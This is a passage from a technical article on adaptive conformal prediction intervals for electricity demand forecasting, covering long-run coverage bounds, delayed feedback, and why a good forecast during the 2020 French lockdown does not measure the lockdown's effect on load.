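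$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the level and widens the next interval.

The guarantee concerns averages. As *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) puts it, the method controls long-run coverage on arbitrary data sequences. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives the bound for any number of forecasts $\tau$:

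$$\frac1\tau\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}Z_t\le\alpha+\frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma\tau}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound on the miss rate over the 56 days of the French lockdown is 30%, which allows up to 16 misses. In the worst case, the interval misses on all of the first twelve days, after which $\alpha_t$ is negative and the interval becomes infinitely wide. The guarantee holds throughout, even though the forecaster has no useful interval for weeks.

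*SPLICE* (2026) calculates that a similar bound comes within one percentage point of the target only after 9,980 steps, about 14 months of hourly forecasts or 27 years of daily ones. The coverage it measured was much closer to the target than this worst case.

Late outcomes weaken the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of $k$ steps the method splits into $k$ separate sequences, each updated once every $k$ steps, and the bound grows in proportion to the delay. In their simulations, the average error jumped by one to four times the standard deviation of the noise after 800 steps and returned to zero 800 steps later. With a coverage target of 90% and the longer of two calibration windows, coverage over the latest 100 steps stayed below 89% for about 100 steps when outcomes arrived at once and for 112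 to 192 steps when they arrived 10 to 40 steps late. These periods last four to eight days for hourly forecasts, but for daily forecasts even 100 steps is longer than the French lockdown. They also picked the best step size for each case afterwards, which a forecaster in March 2020 could not have done.

Longer delays made the dips deeper but not always longer. When only the spread of the errors changed, the intervals stayed too wide for a while after the spread returned to normal. An operator can therefore end up paying for reserves that the grid no longer needs after a reopening.

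Faster methods have the same limit. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recomputes past errors to respond sooner, but still guarantees coverage only over the long run. Fang proves that no method with bounded intervals can guarantee the coverage of every single interval without assumptions about the shifts, because an unforeseen break can move the outcome any distance from an interval that has already been issued. Fang's own method guarantees, with high probability, that the average chance of a miss since the start stays below the target at all times. It does this by keeping a safety margin, and its first intervals are infinitely wide. A version for recent periods needs long windows before its intervals are informative, so it can't guarantee coverage in the first week of a lockdown.

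### A good forecast is not an estimate of the effect

An adapted model can forecast electricity demand well during a lockdown without measuring how much demand the lockdown removed. Measuring that requires comparing the actual load with an estimate of what it would have been without the lockdown.

The old model's errors understate the effect of a lasting break once its lagged loads reflect the change. In the earlier example of a lasting 8 GW drop, the error is only 1.6 GW from the eighth day, a fifth of the true effect. A model that uses only the weather and the calendar avoids this problem. During a lockdown, it would forecast worse than the French model but provide a better basis for estimating the lockdown's effect.

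Adapted coefficients are no more reliable as a measure of the effect. In the temperature example, both fitted versions give a 3 GW fall in demand at 12 degrees, but at 2 degrees one gives a fall of 3 GW and the other a fall of 13 GW. A break term also measures everything that changed on its date. In France, a term that starts on 16 March 2020 combines the effects of the stay-at-home order, school closures and people's own caution.

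Zhang and colleagues define the effect of an event as the change in load relative to the same period without the event. They could calculate it exactly for their synthetic cases, because they had the load both with and without the event. For France in the spring of 2020, only the load with the lockdown was observed, so no later observation can check a model of the load without it.
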